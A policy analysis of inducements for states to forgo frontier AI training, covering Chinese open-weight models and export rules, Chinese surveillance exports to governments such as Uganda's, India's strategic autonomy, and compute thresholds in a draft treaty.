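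Governments tend to adapt existing models, which are not always Chinese. Tanzania is developing a national model that start-ups can build on with either Chinese or American technology. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM machine. Capelouto found that Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco have been more willing to build on Chinese models, but several officials he met worried about undisclosed training data and answers that follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan.

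Countries that download free weights must still pay for the computing to run them. Compressed to four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill the memory of about 18 H100s. That is just above the sixteen-chip cluster that states would have to register under the draft treaty, though the model would fit on fewer chips if they were newer ones with more memory. According to He, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argues that running a large model cheaply remains difficult even for those who have the weights. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that open release moves the cost of computing from China to the countries that use the models.

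### Beijing's controls on its own models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which covered both open and closed models (Nusca, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, 2026). However, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that month that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing their model weights.

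The draft rules that followed on 16 October were milder than the July reports suggested. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订* (2026), an account of the ministry's briefing, sets out how the rules would treat different ways of supplying a model:

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
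| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Controlled technology on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Controlled technology on the customer's own servers | Needs an export licence |

Unlike Washington's order of June 2026, Beijing's draft would control transfers of the technology itself but not online access to it. A foreign ministry could therefore use a Chinese model over the internet without a licence, but might need Beijing's permission to run an unreleased one on its own servers, the arrangement that would make it most independent.

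Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, naming the recipient, country and purpose (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

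For now, China has strong reasons to keep releasing open models. Its laboratories earn little from text models at home and depend increasingly on foreign customers, as Graylin and colleagues explain. But the economist Alicia García Herrero warns in the CEIAS collection that nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can copy, so the companies may run short of money. She expects China to become more protective if it catches up with the United States. The ministry could also stop granting licences automatically.

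In the draft, the ministry also promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and making rules together. China could turn this membership benefit into an inducement by reserving it for members that accept inspections.

### Can a released model reward restraint?

China cannot make access to a published model conditional, because it can neither withhold the model from a state that refuses nor recall it from one that cheats. The model therefore adds nothing to B, the benefit that a state would miss by refusing.

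Publishing model weights can also weaken the restraint it is supposed to reward. A state that starts from strong weights skips the most expensive part of training. Suppose its engineers further train a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each word fragment, on 10 billion fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment, this takes 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. They could improve the model's hacking skills or remove its safeguards while staying below a limit based on computation. A country may still need far more computing power to pass the frontier, but it could get close without breaking the rule.

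Cheap access does have an effect in the other direction, because a government that can use a good model for free has less reason to pay for its own. In the earlier hypothetical example, a home-built frontier model was worth 10, and the state accepted a deal if the promise was at least 60% likely to hold. The table adds the effects of a free model one at a time.

| Cumulative effect of the free model | Lowest acceptable chance that the promise holds |
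|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| A home-built model adds only 7, because the free one already supplies the rest | 42% |
| The programme's chance of success also rises from 30% to 40% | 56% |
| The benefit on offer also falls from 4 to 3, because part of it was access to AI | 70% |

Free model weights can reduce a state's need to develop frontier AI or help it do so, depending on the state. They work best as a substitute in the countries whose restraint matters least. Tanzania and Cameroon were never likely to train a frontier model, so free weights meet their needs and add little risk. India and South Korea have the engineers to build on the weights, and both want AI partly for security and prestige, which a copy of a Chinese model does not supply.

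China's official position makes it even harder to present the offer as a reward. Its Foreign Ministry says that every country has a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", and treats access to technology as a step towards that independence (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*, 2026). Beijing could argue that foundational capabilities don't include frontier AI, but it would then be asking countries to accept a limit just after telling them that they were entitled to build their own AI.

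China could instead offer only compliant states early access to new versions of its models, engineers to install them, or subsidised computing power to run them. It could attach conditions to early weights only until it delivered them, and they would help a recipient's future training programme more than the other two offers. Computing time on a Chinese-run cloud would be safer, because China could renew it after each inspection and block large training runs. But it would be as easy to cut off as an American service, and it would use chips that China's own laboratories want.

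## Chinese surveillance technology and the security of governments

Loans, networks and open models can benefit a whole country. Surveillance technology can also help its rulers stay in power when rivals, protesters or voters at home try to remove them. This kind of security is different from a state's security against foreign attack. As Greitens and Kardon argue in *Security without Exclusivity* (2025), the United States mainly helps its partners deter foreign attacks, while China mainly helps its partners control their own territory and people.

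Many autocrats have more to fear at home than abroad. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) finds that in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2021, elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure accounted for 68% of autocrats' departures from power, and coups and assassinations for another 25%. All other causes, including foreign invasion, accounted for the remaining 7%.

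No American defence treaty commits the United States to keeping a foreign leader in office. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Does China's Growing Security Outreach Matter?*, close ties with powerful democracies tend to bring pressure for freer politics, so an autocrat may see American help as a danger to his position. The United States does train foreign police, and during the Cold War it helped friendly governments against both internal and external enemies. But an American president would find it hard to defend an open promise to protect a ruler from his own voters.

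Some governments accept both kinds of help. The United States works with Vietnam's defence ministry and coast guard to counter China in the South China Sea. In December 2023, Vietnam and China agreed to cooperate on protecting "regime security", including against popular uprisings that both governments call colour revolutions. Hungary and the United Arab Emirates also receive security assistance from both powers.

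### What China supplies

The main product is the "safe city", a policing system that Huawei and other Chinese companies sell to national and local governments. Street cameras send video to a central platform, where software compares faces and number plates with police records and other databases. Officers in a command centre see the matches and can send a patrol. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) found such systems in at least 80 countries. Huawei claimed more than 100, but it had reason to exaggerate.

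Other products work on phones and networks. Meiya Pico reportedly built an app that Chinese police use to extract data from phones during street checks. It has also reportedly helped train foreign officials in digital forensics. Researchers have found that 72 countries have Huawei equipment that can inspect and block internet traffic, and that at least 18 of them have used it for censorship.

China also trains the people who use these tools. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) documents 863 training events for 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. It verifies 12,024 trainees and estimates the total at just over 20,000. A typical course brings ten to thirty officers to a Chinese police college for a few weeks. Much of the teaching concerns ordinary crime, but China has also trained the presidential guard of the Central African Republic. Chinese police advisers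 have spent months at a time working with forces there and in Solomon Islands and Kiribati.

### A contract in Uganda

In 2014 China promised Uganda's capital, Kampala, surveillance equipment worth just under $1.2 million. The system had 20 cameras at ten points. By 2018 the police were monitoring Bobi Wine, a musician who had become the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. According to press investigations that Carter and Carter cite, the police put spyware on his phone, and Huawei engineers who shared their office helped them operate it. The police could then intercept his encrypted messages, listen in and track his location.

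The following year, Uganda's security forces ordered a $126 million face-recognition system from Huawei. Museveni officially won the 2021 election against Wine, but nobody knows how much the surveillance contributed. The tracking of Wine shows what the police wanted from Huawei, but it came before the larger contract and so is not evidence of what the new cameras achieved.

The Philippines said it was buying surveillance technology to reduce crime. In 2018 it agreed to buy a system of 12,000 cameras for about $400 million, with a Chinese state bank lending 94% of the cost. The agreement set targets of cutting crime by 15% and improving police response times by 25%. Huawei has advertised falls in crime in Kenya and Ecuador, but Greitens found almost no rigorous evidence of the technology's effects outside China when she reviewed the subject in 2020.

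### Who buys, and when

The largest study of trade in surveillance AI is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). It covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, collected from company announcements and news reports. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. The study compares these deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots, to separate demand for surveillance from general demand for Chinese technology. By that comparison, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. American exports showed no such pattern.

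They also tested whether governments buy Chinese surveillance AI after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher than usual, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy it that year. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. This suggests that governments buy in response to protest, but the estimates are only just statistically significant. Annual data also cannot show whether a deal in a turbulent year came before or after the protests.

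Two other studies reach different conclusions about the buyers.

| Study | What it counts | Are autocracies likelier buyers? | Do ties with China matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greitens | Policing systems in at least 80 countries, 2008–2019 | Hardly | Yes, states important to China buy more |
| Beraja and colleagues | 1,636 deals by 36 exporting countries, 2008–2021 | Yes | Chinese aid makes no difference |
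| Carter and Carter | 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries, 2000–2017 | No | Yes, recipients of Chinese aid get more |

The findings on autocracies probably differ because the studies count different things. Most of the Huawei projects by value were in communications, including ordinary phone networks, which democracies want as much as autocracies do. Surveillance AI is a narrower product and more obviously useful against opponents.

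### Demand, price and Beijing's strategy

Buyers' needs explain much of the trade. Carter and Carter found that Huawei's projects went mostly to populous and poorer countries, where its low prices, up to 30% below those of competitors, matter most. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese policing systems. War on the Rocks concludes that demand and local politics matter more than any Chinese plan to make other countries more like China.

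Beijing's strategy seems to matter too. *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration* (Greitens, 2025), testimony to a US congressional commission, reports that the level of a country's strategic partnership with China was the best predictor of whether it received Chinese surveillance technology. That result comes from a working paper, and the purchases may have preceded the partnerships. Chinese finance is clearer evidence. Eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on such systems, according to an Institute of Development Studies study reported in Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Chinese loans for the systems require the borrower to buy Chinese technology and services, according to the same study as quoted in ADF Magazine. A government may therefore choose a system for its own reasons and still depend on Beijing to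 finance it.

China has many competitors. Germany came second in smart-city deals, with 124 to China's 158. IBM has run smart-city projects in three Philippine cities, and an Israeli company has supplied Brazil's federal police with tools for examining digital evidence. Of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had published policies restricting such sales. These alternatives weaken any Chinese threat to stop supplying a government that trains frontier models.

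### Effects on repression

Carter and Carter provide the best evidence of what happens after a purchase. For each country that received Huawei technology, they used trends in countries that received none to estimate how much digital repression there would have been without the technology. In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and monitoring of social media rose by 20–25% of the usual gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. They found no clear effect in democracies.

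The measures rely on experts' ratings, which could reflect suspicion of China. But Chinese aid and weapons had no similar effect on the ratings, so general suspicion is unlikely to explain the result. Huawei's technology also did not appear to set off protests that governments then suppressed, though the study does not show whether the technology prevented any protests.

It is less certain whether these tools keep autocrats in power. Beraja and colleagues found that one of 21 non-democracies that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that imported less. If the imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. Governments that buy surveillance systems may also be the most determined to stay in power by other means.

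### Could surveillance buy restraint on frontier AI?

A government can run these systems without frontier AI. Every deal in Beraja and colleagues' data dates from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Newer models could help police read millions of messages, but existing open-weight models can do some of that work. In this respect, surveillance technology weakens a commitment to forgo frontier AI much less than a large training cluster would.

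Surveillance technology could still complicate inspections. If one H100 could analyse 100 camera feeds, a network of 12,000 cameras would need 120 H100s, well above the draft treaty's registration threshold of sixteen. Inspectors would need to enter a police data centre, which a security ministry may be especially reluctant to allow.

A more serious weakness is that governments can already buy the technology, so China would have to offer a discount, a gift or something it does not normally sell. Among the Chinese contracts for which Beraja and colleagues found a price, the median was worth $22.5 million. Even if Huawei's full 30% price advantage applied, a Western equivalent would cost about $10 million more. No government capable of building frontier AI would give it up to save that amount. Help from Chinese police or intelligence officers during a crisis might be worth far more to a frightened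 ruler, but China would then be helping to keep him in power, which fits poorly with its promise not to interfere.

The likely buyers of Chinese surveillance technology are also mostly outside the twelve states that matter most to a limit on frontier AI. Beraja and colleagues found that countries without domestic investment in AI were more likely to import surveillance AI from China. Among the twelve, the offer would probably appeal most to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers do not face competitive national elections, but both have the money to buy elsewhere.

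Maintaining surveillance systems would give China some continuing influence over the governments that use them. Cameras fail, software needs updates, and Uganda's police needed foreign engineers to operate their tools. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili (2025) describes African buyers' dependence as a "leasing" of sovereignty. China could make maintenance conditional on inspections, but a ruler would know that China could also stop maintenance over an unrelated dispute, perhaps during an uprising.

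The bargain might not outlast the ruler either. In Zambia, security forces used Huawei technology to intercept journalists' messages and arrest them under President Edward Lungu, who lost the 2021 election. A successor who had been a target of such surveillance would have little reason to value it, and might reject an AI limit his predecessor had accepted in return. If a ruler had a 5% chance each year of losing power to such an opponent, the bargain would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. A ratified treaty would legally bind the successor, but to have a reason to comply, he would still need a benefit he wanted to keep.

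### The objection on behalf of citizens

The strongest reason not to offer surveillance technology is that it could benefit a ruler while harming his citizens. They would give up whatever a national frontier programme might have brought them, and their government would become better at watching and arresting them. Other inducements can be wasted or enrich officials, but surveillance technology can do harm when it works as the ruler intends.

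Rulers may buy these systems anyway, in which case including them in an AI agreement would add little repression. But it would also give rulers little reason to forgo frontier AI. The offer would be a stronger incentive only if it gave a ruler control that he could not otherwise obtain, and the objection is to giving him that control.

Defenders can also argue that people in violent cities want protection. Brookings (2022) notes that automation can help police solve crimes and sometimes reduce bias, though it can also reinforce it. Safeguards can work, as they did in Costa Rica, where the president set up a unit that collected confidential personal data and closed it after prosecutors raided his offices. But courts and a free press are weakest in the countries whose rulers value surveillance most.

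A third defence is that everyone, including the citizens under surveillance, would gain if the agreement prevented a catastrophe. This argument is persuasive if the state could build frontier AI and would accept only surveillance technology in return for forgoing it. But few likely buyers could build it, and China could offer debt relief or computing time instead, so those conditions would rarely hold.

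Help with ordinary crime is easier to defend. China could offer training in drug investigations or forensic work without face recognition or phone monitoring. The United States could support this more openly, since it has its own agreements with China's police ministry and held talks with China on drug intelligence in February 2026 (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026, *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*). A ruler who mainly fears protesters would value such training less, but a successor would be more likely to want it.

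## India between the American and Chinese offers

India restricts Chinese technology and avoids alliances, so Chinese policing systems and an American defence treaty are both unlikely to appeal to it. Its leaders call their policy strategic autonomy, which means working closely with several rival powers while staying free to decide each question separately. India practised non-alignment during the Cold War, though it signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. It now belongs to both the Quad, with the United States, Japan and Australia, and BRICS, with China and Russia.

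India is the hardest state to win over to a limit on frontier AI. It has more than 1.4 billion people and, by Stanford's count, more AI authors and inventors than Germany or Britain. It also has its own nuclear weapons and no defence treaty with the United States, so Washington cannot threaten to withdraw a security guarantee. China's usual promise of non-interference means little to India, whose army faces China's along a disputed border.

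### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. India refused to sign it in 1968. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear aid, and the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. When India tested weapons again in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions.

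In 2005 Washington offered to reopen civil nuclear trade with India. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to international inspectors and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and did not open the other eight reactors to inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules in September 2008, and the two governments signed their agreement a month later.

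Indian officials could conclude that a state gets a better offer if it refuses an unequal treaty, builds the capability and waits. But India waited 34 years after its first test, while Japan and South Korea joined the treaty and imported nuclear technology. The offer also came when Washington wanted a stronger India to balance China. Pakistan asked for a similar agreement and did not get one. Chaudhuri (2026) recalls in *Securing Access to Frontier AI* that even India's deal took enormous effort and succeeded because the White House pushed for it. No American company has since built a reactor under the agreement, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

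Holding out would be riskier for India with AI than it was with nuclear technology. India had uranium and could build its own reactors, so its nuclear program could continue slowly without foreign suppliers. But it makes no advanced AI chips, and the ones it imports soon go out of date. The 2008 compromise would not work for AI, because a single large cluster closed to inspectors could be enough to break a limit on frontier training.

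### India's chips and models

The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, has 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) to spend over five years. More than 40% of that is for computing, according to an analysis cited in Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). Private companies supply the chips, and Indian start-ups and researchers rent them at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour. The scheme had 38,231 chips by March 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026), and in October the government was taking bids for another 10,000.

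Demand has been weak. By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million chip-hours, according to a parliamentary reply reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole stock of chips could deliver that many hours in about ten days. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that officials will therefore encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity worldwide.

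The government will also buy five years of time on the 10,000 new chips. At 115 rupees an hour, the average price in earlier rounds, this would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half the mission's total budget.

The mission supports 20 model projects. One of the builders, the start-up Sarvam AI, has released a model with 105 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3. Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* reports that Sarvam was in talks to raise $300 million, less than a twentieth of the projected cost of the leading training run in 2028.

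India could still break a strict limit. The mission's first round of bidding included 12,896 H100s. Working together, they could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under a day. The chips in that round came from ten companies, so they do not form one cluster. But the government has also ordered a single system for a data centre in Delhi. The system can perform about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and if it sustained that speed in training, it would reach the ceiling in ten and a half days.

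### Dependence on American and Chinese technology

American companies are building much of India's AI infrastructure. According to Chaudhuri, Microsoft and Google invested more than $30 billion in the eight months to May 2026. India also depends on foreign chips, which its technology ministry describes as "primarily manufactured in one country" (quoted in TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*). In July 2026 the cabinet approved another 1.27 trillion rupees (about $13 billion) for the semiconductor industry (Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026)). Three of the twelve chip projects approved under the wider programme had begun commercial production by August, but a domestic rival to Nvidia remains a distant prospect.

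Since 2020 India has been much stricter with Chinese companies. In April 2020 it began requiring government approval for all investment from countries that share a land border with India. In June a border clash killed 20 Indian soldiers, and India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. It later made Chinese bidders for public contracts obtain security clearance and left Huawei out of its 5G trials.

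These rules do little to stop Indians from using Chinese open-weight models, because developers can download them without any Chinese company investing or operating in India. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reports that Indian companies were increasingly considering two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and GLM-5.2. Chaudhuri thinks it would be close to reckless to let closed Chinese models search Indian systems for security flaws. He adds that Indian developers care more about what open Chinese models can do than about the politics of using them.

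### The tariff dispute

In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on Indian goods from 25% to 50% because India was buying Russian oil. Russia supplied over 40% of India's oil imports that year, according to ORF's *Balancing Strategic Alignment with Economic Nationalism*. India's trade surplus with the United States fell from $3.17 billion in April to $1.73 billion by November.

Trump removed the extra tariff in February 2026, and the overall rate was to fall further, to 18% (Thompson Hine's *President Trump Lowers IEEPA Based Tariffs on India* (2026)). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says he did so because India had committed to stop buying Russian oil. In the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years. Both countries promised to increase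 trade in AI chips. Another clause, reprinted in *USA reciprocal tariff reduction for India* (2026), covers cooperation on export controls.

India mainly gained relief from a penalty Washington had imposed six months earlier, so the deal is better evidence about coercion than about inducements. If the White House is right about the oil commitment, tariffs led India to change an oil supplier. Sanctions after 1998, however, did not make it give up nuclear weapons. Pressure may therefore work better on India's purchases than on capabilities it considers essential, though these are only two cases.

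### Joining Pax Silica but not WAICO

India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, during the AI summit it hosted in Delhi, where companies announced $200 billion of investment commitments. Jacob Helberg, who leads the grouping for Washington, rejected "weaponised dependency" at the signing (Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*).

Less than four months later, the American export controls of June 2026 cut India off from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Early that month, Indian media had reported that India was gaining access to an earlier version of Mythos, according to The Wire. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The controls strengthened calls in India for a $5 billion fund for domestic AI.

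S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, raised the issue of access to American models in Washington in late June. Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout* quotes him as saying, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs." He said the United States had given assurances that access "will not be an issue" for trusted partners. In the same article, Helberg promised only a "gradual, measured approach". In early July India was still waiting for Mythos, and Krishnan's ministry was testing critical software with other models that he rated 60–70% as capable.

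India nonetheless moved closer to the American grouping. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration, which the State Department says turns the group's shared principles into "a working partnership" (The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026)). The declaration does not name China, ban particular suppliers, or give India an automatic right to controlled technology, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026). India could therefore sign without giving up much autonomy.

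India did not join WAICO, whose founders include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Nine days before the founders signed, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a UN meeting in Geneva that the global dialogue on AI must take place at the United Nations (Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). India's preference for the UN may partly explain why it stayed out. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week, suggests security concerns and geopolitical ties as reasons. It warns that India, which hosted that year's BRICS summit, could become isolated because many other BRICS members had joined.

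These choices say little about whether India would forgo frontier AI, since neither grouping asks for that.

### Objections to unequal rules

In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, used the term "nuclear apartheid" for the division between states allowed to have nuclear weapons and states forbidden to have them. An AI limit that also stopped American and Chinese training would be less unequal. But the two powers would keep the best existing models, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues they alone could change the rules. The recognised nuclear powers promised in 1968 to negotiate disarmament, but the United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads each. Indian negotiators would therefore have reason to doubt that the inequality in AI would be temporary.

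A commentary from IMPRI, an Indian research institute, compares America's position in AI with its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. It describes a fear that Washington could use such a lead to dominate every other country. Anyone who shares that fear would prefer no limit on frontier AI to one that preserved the lead.

India also objects on behalf of poorer countries. Kirti Vardhan Singh said in Geneva that these countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI. A ceiling on training compute set now could prevent this. The effect would depend on how high the ceiling was. A model that uses 105 billion parameters for each token would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after about 1.6 trillion tokens, fewer than large models usually need. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same model could train on a hundred times as much text, and India's present projects could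 probably continue.

### What might persuade India

| Offer | Value to India | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to models | High, especially for cybersecurity | Washington cut access without notice in June 2026 |
| Chip supply | Low while existing chips stand idle, higher later | Chips can also train frontier models |
| A seat in decisions | High, because it answers the objection to unequal rules | Both powers would have to share control |
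| Security commitment | Moderate, because of the border dispute | India avoids alliances and has its own nuclear weapons |

Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer quoted by Gupta, wants India to ask for "allied-tier treatment" or a transparent framework for trusted partners. Allied status would not have helped in June, when Japan and Britain lost access too. A notice period, compensation and a stored copy of an older model would protect India better. India also has some leverage. Chaudhuri expects India to make its market harder to enter if American companies withhold their best models. That prospect gives those companies a reason to lobby for continued access.

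More chips would be a weak reward while India's suppliers of computing time are looking for customers abroad. A guarantee of future chip supply would be worth more. If India sells computing time worldwide, a foreign developer could train a frontier model there, so inspectors would need to check who rents the chips as well as what Indian companies do.

A seat on the body that sets the limit would probably do the most to answer India's objections, and India would want the founding treaty to include it. In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admits members by consensus, and China has blocked its entry. A promise to consider India for an AI council later could end the same way. The United States and China might resist giving a third country a veto, but they could let India vote on changes to the limit without letting it delay an urgent inspection.

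On security, a verified halt to Chinese frontier training would suit India better than an American promise to defend it. A halt would remove one reason for India to develop frontier AI itself, the fear of a neighbouring rival with far better AI. India would need access to the results of inspections in China, since it would not accept Beijing's word. The United States could also help protect Indian power grids and banks from AI-enabled attacks without an alliance.

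India's programme is still small, so the benefit offered might not have to be large. In the earlier invented example, a state whose programme had only a 10% chance of success would accept a promise that was 20% likely to hold. If the harm to India from a broken promise were 4 instead of 1, the promise would have to be 50% likely to hold. India's trouble with American models in June and its history with nuclear suppliers suggest that it would consider the harm large. Extra protection against a broken promise may therefore persuade India more than extra technology.

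The nuclear precedent also gives India a reason to delay, because a stronger programme could win it better terms. The United States and China would do better to make their offer before the Indian government's five-year purchase of computing time gives more Indian companies a stake in large-scale training.

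## Other non-aligned states, and a request made by both powers

Many other states hedge as India does, keeping ties with both powers so as not to depend on either. Rivalry gives them better offers, because each power may try to outbid the other, and it lets them turn to one power if the other refuses them. In July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help Egypt pay for a dam at Aswan. Two years later the Soviet Union agreed to lend money for it, and Egypt built the dam.

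A state with this fallback is harder to persuade to forgo frontier AI. In the earlier invented example, suppose the rival power would supply half of the benefit without asking for anything on AI. The state would then accept the deal only if it were certain the promise would hold.

Hedging also has risks, since a power may withhold its best technology from a state that buys from its rival, as the United Arab Emirates found when it sought F-35s. At present Washington objects to hedging more than Beijing does. A Chinese position paper of July 2026, quoted by The Next Web, says that all countries may "independently choose their paths" in digital technology, whereas the State Department's draft letter on choosing sides would make them pick one grouping. China is more tolerant because most of the states with chips and laboratories already lean towards the United States, so it gains when they keep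 their options open.

### Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil

| State | Ties to the United States | Ties to China | What it could give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica member, plans to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips | WAICO member | A state supercomputer, future hosting |
| Indonesia | Trade deal of 2025, Nvidia chips in private data centres | Founding member of WAICO | Hosting |
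| Saudi Arabia | Approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips | Comprehensive strategic partnership, Huawei networks | A national AI programme, large-scale hosting |
| Brazil | Endorsed the Clean Network's principles in 2020 | Huawei networks, a planned TikTok data centre | Hosting |

Kazakhstan can belong to both groupings because neither requires much of its members. It borders both Russia and China, so it has good reason to want a more distant partner as well. In 2025 it opened a supercomputer built from Nvidia chips, with an advertised speed of about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, the machine would take about 23 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Kazakhstan could therefore exceed a limit this strict, though it is far from being able to build a frontier model.

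Indonesia joined both BRICS and WAICO, but it also negotiated its American tariff down from a threatened 32% to 19% in July 2025. Hosting matters because foreign companies can use chips in Indonesia's data centres even if Indonesia has no frontier researchers of its own. In 2025 a Shanghai company, INF Tech, reportedly arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips owned by an Indonesian telecoms operator. If each chip did the work of two and a half H100s, together they could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in about two days.

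Membership of a grouping is a poor guide to how much a state depends on either power. Saudi Arabia appears to have joined neither grouping by August 2026, although the published lists were incomplete. But its state-backed AI company, Humain, relies on American chip licences, while the oil company Aramco builds on Chinese models. The chips approved for Humain in November 2025 could together reach the same ceiling in just over three hours. Of these four states, only Saudi Arabia is among the twelve that matter most to a limit on frontier AI.

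Brazil hedges mainly through trade. China buys more than a quarter of its exports, and in December 2025 TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, announced a data centre in Brazil that would cost about $38 billion. Earlier that year Trump had raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%, in part because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, but the courts still convicted him. A state with another large customer can more easily resist such pressure, though Brazil might have gone ahead with the trial even without its trade with China.

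### Why pay a state that could not build frontier AI?

Saudi Arabia would give up an expensive ambition, but most states could not have built frontier AI anyway, so the United States and China would need to offer them little to forgo it. A state with no programme would get nothing by refusing the deal. If the benefit were 0.5 and the loss from a broken promise only 0.1, because the state had nothing to dismantle, it would accept a promise that was just 17% likely to be kept.

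One reason for either power to offer non-aligned states something in return is that they could otherwise host foreign developers. A developer whose own government has banned large training runs could rent chips in any country with enough electricity, and a limit would give developers a new motive to look for one. The United States already worries about developers renting chips abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

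Small states with no AI laboratories could also help stop smuggling, because chips bound for a secret cluster would pass through their ports and trading companies. Paying for customs officers and a chip register in those states would probably cost far less than searching for the cluster later.

These states' votes also matter in the Security Council, where a resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. Even if all five permanent members agreed, they would need four of the ten elected members, and many of those seats go to states with no prospect of frontier AI. Buying votes one by one would look bad, and elected members serve only two years. A benefit open to every compliant state would avoid both problems.

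Fairness also matters for practical reasons, because rewarding only states with large clusters would give every other government an incentive to build one before signing. A basic benefit for all compliant states would weaken that incentive, although the states with the most to give up would still need more. Giving 150 states $20 million each per year in training, computing time or customs support would cost $3 billion a year, less than 0.5% of what America's biggest technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026.

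### What changes if the powers ask together

While the two powers compete, a state that refuses one can turn to the other. If both make the same request and both refuse to supply frontier training, that option disappears. In the earlier example, the state's own programme had a 30% chance of success and was worth 2. If joint denial of chips halves that chance to 15%, the programme is worth only 0.15 × 10 − 1 = 0.5. The deal is worth 5q − 1, where q is the chance that the promise holds, so it matches the programme's value when q is 0.3. The state now needs the promise to be only 30% likely to hold, down from 60%.

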